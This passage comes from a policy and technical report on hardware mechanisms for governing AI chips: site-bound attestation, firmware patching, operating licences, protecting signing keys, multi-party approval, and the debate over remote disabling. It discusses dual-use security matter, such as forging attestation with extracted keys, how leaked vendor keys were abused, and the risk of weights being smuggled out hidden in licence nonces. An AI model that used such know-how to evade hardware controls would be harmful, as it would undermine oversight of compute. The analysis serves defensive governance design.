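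The simplest protection is to record less detail. An hourly average of a rack's power use would show that a tray had been missing all afternoon but reveal little about the individual steps of a training run. A camera could cover only the rack doors and take pictures too infrequently to capture the flickering of lights on network equipment. The network meter could count bytes without storing the contents of the traffic.

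Inspectors who need more detail can examine it on site. The IAEA either transmits its surveillance data securely or has inspectors review it at the facility. For chips, a computer that both sides had inspected could stay in the building, compare the detailed records with the declared activity and release only a list of discrepancies. Both sides could put their own seals on it. The owner would have to trust that the computer didn't leak anything, and the inspectors would have to trust that the owner hadn't altered it, so it would need much the same protection as a guarantee processor.

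### Tying attestation to a site or an organisation

Some newer proposals try to get the benefit of a guarded data centre without sending an inspector. They respond to physical attacks such as TEE.fail. An ordinary attestation report doesn't show whether the server is in a guarded data centre or on an attacker's workbench.

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) combines two signed reports. One comes from the server processor's TEE, and the other from a trusted platform module, a security component that records how the server started. The cloud company certifies the module's key. Both reports include measurements of the same start-up process, so a verifier can check that they match. An attacker who combined a report from a workbench with one from a real data centre should fail this check. The researchers built a prototype with Intel processors on Google Cloud. AMD's processors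 lack some of the measurements the design needs.

Sakurai's TEE Anchor is simpler and needs no extra module. It works as follows:

1. The organisation that manages a server reads the processor's unique identifier from data signed by the manufacturer.
2. The organisation signs a certificate saying that this processor belongs to it.
3. When the server later produces an attestation report, the verifier checks that the report and the certificate contain the same identifier.

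If an attacker extracts the attestation key from a server at home and uses it to forge reports, the verifier rejects them because the manufacturer's certificate links the key to a processor that the organisation has not certified. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds in Sakurai's tests on Intel processors, compared with the 300 to 550 milliseconds he cites for reports from the modules that *Proof of Cloud* uses. The organisation can also withdraw a certificate without waiting for the manufacturer.

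A matching identifier shows that the organisation vouched for the processor, but not where the processor is now. If someone stole it, or if the organisation sold it and forgot to withdraw the certificate, the check would still succeed.

#### When the operator is the suspect

Both proposals assume that the company running the data centre is honest. Rezabek and colleagues treat this company as a disinterested third party because they expect a cloud company to lose more in reputation and future revenue from a physical attack than it could gain. Sakurai excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's own machines.

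This is reasonable if a developer under investigation rents chips from a large cloud company with thousands of other customers. It is less convincing if the developer provides most of the company's revenue, and it fails if the developer owns the data centre or a state controls both. A dishonest operator could open the servers and still sign true statements about which building they are in.

Several independent organisations could instead vouch for where a processor is. Sakurai describes the Proof of Cloud Alliance, a separate project whose members jointly maintain a register linking processors to physical locations. Adding a machine requires a majority vote and supporting evidence, for example from a visit by members. Sakurai considers these procedures costly compared with TEE Anchor, but independent witnesses would be worth the expense between rival states.

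An inspectorate could sign a certificate for each device after examining its enclosure and sealing its rack. It would expire after a few months unless an inspector renewed it, or sooner if a seal or camera indicated an unexplained opening. A verifier would then have recent evidence from someone other than the operator, though the operator could still tamper with a device the day after the visit and go undetected if the seals and cameras missed it.

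## Updates, operating licences and the keys that authorise them

When an inspector or a researcher finds a way past a chip's protection, somebody has to repair every chip that shares the flaw. The owner has the chips and may benefit from the flaw, so the authority needs a way to make the owner install the repair. An operating licence can do this, because a chip that needs a new licence every few weeks can also be made to require new firmware. But licences also give whoever signs them power over every chip that depends on them.

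### From a reported flaw to a repaired fleet

Suppose a researcher finds a firmware error that lets an owner reset a guarantee processor's count of operations and, on some devices, copy the identity key. The response would have five steps:

1. **Report:** The researcher tells the designers privately. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, suggests paying for such reports, ideally with the chipmakers' money so that they have a reason to make the design secure.
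2. **Patch:** The designers correct the error, and the parties that control updates sign the new firmware.
3. **Revoke:** Verifiers stop accepting signatures from any key that the flaw may have exposed.
4. **Re-attest:** Each device signs a report that it is running the new firmware and will refuse older versions.
5. **Restrict or recall:** The authority limits what it accepts from devices that nobody can repair, or takes them back.

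Publishing the patch also reveals the flaw, because anyone can compare the old firmware with the new. This is easy if the design is open. A dishonest owner who didn't know about the flaw could then learn how to exploit it and delay installing the patch.

Revoking a key casts doubt on everything it has signed. If a device signed a genuine training certificate in March and an attacker copied its key in June, the attacker can forge a certificate dated March. A verifier can tell the two apart only if the register, or some other outside record, received the genuine certificate before June.

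A device whose key has leaked can't prove its identity over a network, because the attacker can sign the same messages. An inspector would have to visit the device, watch it create a new key and register that key. At 20 minutes per chip, a fleet of 100,000 would take one inspector about 4,200 working days. AMD's method of giving each firmware version a different key could avoid these visits, but only if the root secret behind the keys is still safe.

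### What an update cannot fix

| Flaw | What an update can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Error in replaceable firmware | Correct it | An attacker already in control may fake the installation |
| Badly specified rule | Replace the rule | Models trained under the old rule still exist |
| Copied identity key | Stop the same leak from happening again | The copy still works until verifiers reject it |
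| Error in permanent boot code | Sometimes make the error harder to reach | The error stays in the silicon |
| Weak circuit, such as memory encryption that repeats itself | Sometimes add a check or switch off a function | The weakness stays until someone replaces the chip |
| Stolen signing key | Replace the key on chips that accept the update | Chips in the thief's hands keep trusting the old key |

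Recalling a fleet of 100,000 chips worth $69,000 each would require replacing $6.9 billion of hardware, so an authority would probably try restrictions first. It could accept claims from the flawed chips only if they were at a site with cameras and seals, or it could treat them as unequipped chips and rely on the register and inspections. These measures work for verification, but they can't restore an enforced limit that an owner has already removed.

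### How a deadline limits the life of a flaw

Petrie and Aarne say voluntary updates are enough for verification, because an attestation report shows which firmware version a device is running. For enforcement, they propose that each licence state the oldest firmware version it will work with. An owner who refuses an update can then use the chip only until the current licence runs out. As an example, Petrie and colleagues say devices might have to update every three months.

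If the designers need p days to produce a signed patch, and a licence lasts L days, an owner who renewed just before the patch came out can use the flaw for up to

p + L

days after the first report. With p at 30 and L at 90, that is 120 days, enough to train a model like DeepSeek's V3 twice. If renewals are spread evenly, the average is 75 days. Weekly licences would reduce the maximum to 37 days. Aarne and Petrie suggest starting with a lifetime of perhaps one month, then extending it once the firmware has proved stable.

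These figures exclude the time before anyone reports the flaw, which no deadline can limit. The deadline fails if the flaw gives the attacker control of the code that enforces it.

Delayed installation is a particular problem when an update tightens a treaty's rules. Aarne and Petrie warn that a state could wait until its rivals had installed the new version and then be the only one still able to break the new rules. A common expiry date would reduce this advantage, but every chip in the world would then depend on the same update arriving on time.

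Forced updates can also do damage. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. An authority could test each update on 1% of chips first, but the other 99% would go longer without the fix.

### How an operating licence works

Petrie's 2024 proposal uses security features that many chips already have. A licence is a small file containing the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of, for example, 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles. A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles per second would use that up in just under a week. The procedure is as follows:

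1. The owner sends the regulator a list of chips, along with any information the regulator requires about their location and purpose.
2. The regulator signs licences for the approved chips. The chipmaker can distribute them without being able to create its own.
3. The owner loads the licences onto the chips. A chip needs no internet connection, because someone can carry the files into the building.
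4. The chip checks that the signature is valid, that the licence is for this chip and that its number is higher than that of any licence the chip has already used.
5. The chip permanently records the licence number, adds the allowance to its meter and starts work.
6. When the meter reaches zero, the chip looks for another licence.

If the chip finds no other licence, it stops computing until the owner supplies one. O'Gara and colleagues also describe a milder version in which the chip keeps running at reduced capacity. Cutting capacity to 10% would still seriously hinder frontier training, since repeating V3's 56-day run on the same number of chips would take about a year and a half.

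#### Remembering used licences

The chip must record which licences it has used, or the owner could load the same one repeatedly. Ordinary flash memory isn't safe enough, because the owner could save its contents and restore them later. Petrie prefers eFuses, tiny components that a chip can change only once. An existing chip may have only tens or hundreds of unused ones. If each licence used one eFuse, 20 would be enough for a licence every three months over five years, and 100 would allow one every 18 days. The number of unused eFuses could therefore limit how quickly an authority can cut off a chip.

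An owner might also save unused licences in case the regulator stops issuing them. To prevent this, the regulator could sign new licences for a chip only after receiving proof that it has used its old ones.

#### Cycles or calendar time

A cycle counter is simpler than a secure clock because it doesn't have to run while the chip is off. But an allowance equal to 90 days of continuous work lasts 180 days on a chip that is busy half the time. An owner could also leave chips idle to save up allowance on an old firmware version. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring usage reports to reveal this. A real-time clock solves the problem, but it needs a battery and protection against an owner slowing it down.

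Attackers can also target the meter. Petrie proposes comparing several of the chip's internal clocks and cancelling the remaining allowance if the clocks don't match. The check has to happen during operations that the chip can't avoid, or an attacker might find a way to compute without triggering it.

#### Licences that answer a fresh request

A chip can create a random number and accept only a licence that contains it, which saves the chip from having to remember old licences. The security blocks in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* work this way. Each block starts with an allowance of zero when the chip powers on, and stops an essential part of the chip from working unless it receives a valid licence. A smuggler who switched the chip off to ship it would therefore need a new licence on arrival.

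A smuggled chip could still get a licence if a front company forwarded the chip's request to the regulator as if the chip had never moved. A valid request shows that the chip exists but not where it is, so the regulator would still need a location check or an inspection to expose the false application.

Random requests also have to leave the data centre. The paper estimates that they total about 10 kilobytes per chip and acknowledges that this may worry owners of isolated sites. That total matches about 600 blocks, each sending a 16-byte random number. With the 10,000 blocks the paper also considers, each chip would send 160 kilobytes per renewal, and a fleet of 100,000 chips would send 16 gigabytes. Nine renewals could then carry as much data as a 72-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter. A buyer who suspected a backdoor could not easily tell random numbers from encrypted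 weights.

One variant avoids random numbers by combining each block's identity with a count of its used licences. The authority could predict the next value, so no data would have to leave the building, and licences could enter through a data diode, which lets data travel in only one direction. But the authority could also sign licences in advance, which would make stockpiling possible again.

#### How soon it could work

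Petrie roughly estimates three months to develop a proof of concept and six for a more robust version, with deployment possible within a year. The design should be simpler than the limit on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia added to gaming cards in 2021, because a licence check doesn't have to recognise a particular type of workload.

In March 2021 Nvidia accidentally released a driver that removed that limit from one card, and withdrawing the driver did not remove the copies people had already downloaded. In 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that got around the limit on most of the affected cards. A licence check might prevent that kind of workaround, but it would not protect against an accidental release, because a single mistaken release with a valid signature could remove the restrictions on every chip that accepts it.

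Firmware that requires an operating licence would not reach most chips already in the wrong hands. Their owners have no reason to install it, so the hundreds of thousands of chips that have probably been smuggled to China would keep running. Embedded security blocks can't help with these chips either, because adding the blocks requires a new chip design.

### Signing keys as a target

An attacker who steals the regulator's private key can issue unlimited licences without touching a chip. Stealing the chipmaker's firmware key may be even more useful, because in Petrie's design the firmware contains the public key used to check licences. Anyone who can sign firmware can replace that public key with their own. An employee with authority to sign releases could do the same without stealing a key.

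Hardware makers have lost control of signing keys several times. No public case seems to involve an AI chip's firmware key, but these three show how much recovery depends on where the trusted key is stored.

| Leak | Consequence | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 2022: hackers published two expired certificates for signing Windows drivers | Criminals used them to sign malware, which Windows could still accept | Computer administrators and Microsoft could block the certificates |
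| MSI, 2023: a ransomware group published keys for PC firmware and for Intel's Boot Guard start-up check | False firmware could appear genuine on affected products | New firmware could not replace the Boot Guard key fused into existing machines |
| American Megatrends, found in 2024: a test key had leaked, and manufacturers had shipped it in hundreds of computer models | An attacker with control of a machine could bypass its secure boot | Manufacturers or owners could install a new key |

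After its breach, MSI told customers to download firmware only from its official website. That advice helps owners avoid malware, but it doesn't stop an owner who wants to install forged firmware, as the owner of a licensed AI chip might.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* builds the authority's public key permanently into the silicon. An attacker who dismantles the chip finds no secret, and nobody can replace the key with a false one. But as with Boot Guard, if the matching private key is stolen, nobody can stop the chip from accepting signatures made with it. The paper proposes using different keys for different batches to limit the damage, though each new key would require a change to the manufacturing masks.

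Losing a key can be as serious as having it stolen. If someone destroyed every copy of the licensing key, the chips would stop when their allowances ran out and might never start again. The paper recommends encrypted backups in several places and specialised hardware to protect them. Each backup reduces the risk of loss but adds a copy that could be stolen, which is one reason to require more than one key for any authorisation.

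### Approval by several parties

Under a k-of-n rule, a chip accepts an update only if at least k of n designated parties have signed it. Petrie and Aarne describe a signature check in which the chip ignores unknown signers and counts each party only once. The parties can keep their keys in different countries and never have to bring them together.

Suppose there are five keys and an attacker has a 5% chance of compromising each one. If the compromises are independent, the chance of getting at least three is

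10(0.05)<sup>3</sup>(0.95)<sup>2</sup> + 5(0.05)<sup>4</sup>(0.95) + (0.05)<sup>5</sup>,

or about 0.12%, compared with 5% for a single key. But three parties can also block an update by refusing to sign. The next table assumes that each party separately has a 5% chance of being unable or unwilling to sign.

| Signatures required out of five | Chance that an attacker can approve an update | Chance that refusals block an update |
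|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.00003% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 23% |

As with layers of defence, a shared weakness would change these figures. If all five parties stored their keys in the same model of security device, and there was a 1% chance of a flaw that exposed all the keys, the risk under a three-of-five rule would rise from 0.12% to 1.1%. Refusals are even less likely to be independent, because allied governments may vote together.

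Every route to the same result has to be protected by the same signing rule. If licences need three signatures but the chipmaker can replace the firmware with a single signature, and that key also has a 5% chance of compromise, the overall risk is 5.1% and nearly all the benefit of the extra signatures is lost.

Updates can also change who approves later updates. An attacker who compromised three of the five keys could sign an update that removes the two honest parties, who could not then reverse it. Petrie and Aarne allow different thresholds for different changes, so the parties could require all five signatures to change the list of signers and fewer to adjust a number within an agreed range.

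#### When the parties disagree

Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto over new rules. If an update needs k of n votes, a state or bloc must hold n − k + 1 votes to block it alone. (Their paper gives n − k, but if an update needs three of five votes, two refusals still leave enough to pass it.) Their basic proposal instead requires every approver to sign each change, which protects all of them from hostile rules but lets the most risk-tolerant one block a restriction that the others consider urgent.

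A veto becomes much more powerful when the current firmware is about to expire. An approver could refuse to sign anything until the others made concessions, and if they did not, every chip would stop. An approver that had secretly freed its own chips would have an even stronger reason to refuse, because only its rivals' chips would stop.

Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest requiring fewer signatures to extend the life of the current version. If one signature is enough, nobody can force that version to expire by refusing to sign, but an approver can agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old version for its own data centres. Requiring a majority makes this harder, though two of three approvers could still shut out the third.

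A technical remedy is to keep each approver's key in a device that numbers everything it signs and rejects any request to sign two conflicting versions. With five approvers and a threshold of three for both updates and extensions, any two successful votes share at least one signer. Two conflicting versions could therefore both become valid only if that signer's device failed to enforce the rule and signed both. Building such a system is still an open research problem, and everyone would have to trust the signing devices as much as the chips.

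### The dispute over remote control

Supporters of operating licences want to stop smuggled chips from working, which locating them does not do. There is a precedent for disabling stolen equipment. In 2022, after Russian troops took almost $5 million of farm machinery from a dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol, CNN reported that someone had locked the machines remotely and the thieves could not use them.

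Representative Foster has wanted such a power for AI chips since at least May 2025, when he told Reuters that he planned a bill to track chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting. The Chip Security Act, which he helped introduce that month, included only the tracking (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). According to CSIS, the draft prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process and postponed measures such as performance reductions until after a feasibility study.

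In November 2026 Foster returned to the idea by announcing a planned licence-checking bill. ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?* gives early 2027 as the bill's target date. The plan was then only an announcement, so many details are missing, including who would sign the licences. When a chip would check its licence could matter a lot. If it checked only when it started or connected, an owner could keep it running indefinitely after the licence expired, whereas a chip with a limited allowance would stop.

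Nvidia rejects the whole approach. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its chips do not and should not contain kill switches or backdoors, because these would give hackers a way in. He compared such features to the Clipper chip, which the US government proposed in 1993 for encrypting telephone calls, with the authorities holding the keys. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could defeat the chip's mechanism for government access, partly because it relied on a 16-bit check value, which has only 65,536 possibilities.

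The comparison with Clipper is only partly fair, because an operating licence doesn't let the authority read anyone's data. But it supports the concern that a government control can have a flaw nobody notices before deployment. An error in a licence check could do more harm than Clipper's flaw if it stopped a whole fleet of chips.

Foreign buyers have a different concern, that a government could use operating licences as leverage in a trade dispute. When China's regulator questioned Nvidia about location checks, the company could deny that they were backdoors. That denial would be less convincing for operating licences, because their purpose is to let someone outside the data centre decide whether the chips run. A government could apply pressure just by delaying new licences. If an owner expects to use 100,000 chips worth $6.9 billion for three years, each day without licences wastes about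 $6.3 million of the hardware's value.

#### Open designs

An open design would let buyers look for hidden commands and check that a licence can only add to an allowance. That is a good answer to the fear of secret access if inspectors can also confirm that the factory followed the design. Buyers could still be coerced, though, because they would need the next licence.

#### The owner's consent

If owners use the mechanism only for verification, they keep control and could also choose which updates to install. Aarne and Petrie point out that updates would then tend only to loosen the rules, because few owners would volunteer for a new restriction. Buyers would have little to fear from such a chip, but the authority could not force anyone to patch a security flaw, and a smuggler would never agree to being locked out.

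#### Fallback rules

When its licence expires, a chip could fall back on a basic set of permissions instead of stopping. Petrie and colleagues suggest allowing any computation on a small enough cluster, as well as specific workloads that an authority has irrevocably approved, such as running a model known to be safe. Hospitals or companies that depended on an approved model could then keep using it during a political dispute.

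Choosing how much to allow is difficult. Twenty chips might be enough to fine-tune a model like V3, so a fallback that permits clusters of that size would also permit some dangerous work. Approving a model could turn out to be a mistake if someone later discovered a way to misuse it. Petrie and Aarne also warn that nobody could force owners to patch a flaw in permissions designed to be irrevocable. Early devices would probably also struggle to confirm that a small cluster wasn't secretly part of a larger one.

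#### Limits on remote commands

Designers can make some forms of sabotage impossible by omitting the command that would cause them. For example, no outside message can trigger the flexHEG enclosure's self-destruct mechanism. Similarly, a licensing system could accept messages that extend a licence but none that shorten it. If renewal were refused, the owner would have until the current licence expired to challenge the refusal or find another supplier.

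Longer licences give more protection to owners, but also to smugglers. A 90-day licence would let a diverted cluster finish a training run like V3's, while a seven-day licence would give an honest owner only a week to resolve a dispute. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests licences that last days, with satellite links or couriers as a backup if the network fails. These backups would not help an owner if the authority refused to sign a new licence.

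It might also help if authorities could prove which licences and updates they had and had not issued. A signed licence proves that the authority issued it, but proving that no licence exists is harder. Such proof could show a treaty partner that a missing chip had received no licence and should therefore have stopped working. Petrie and Aarne think a similar proof for updates would need evidence from every device that holds the signing key.

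#### Vetoes and alternative licensors

Several governments could share control of licences in two ways. If all of them have to sign each licence, any one can shut down everyone's chips by refusing. If a licence from any one of them is enough, they can disable a chip only if they all refuse, which Aarne and Petrie see as a protection against abuse.

The second arrangement would probably remove the fear of coercion for any state with its own signing key, but it would also let that state license chips that the others considered stolen. This could be acceptable under a treaty in which each state's chips are already on a shared register and the main worry is theft by criminals. It would defeat the purpose of US export controls, because China could license the chips that smugglers had brought in. Enforcing those controls requires licences that China can't issue, and Chinese buyers have reason to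 fear such licences.
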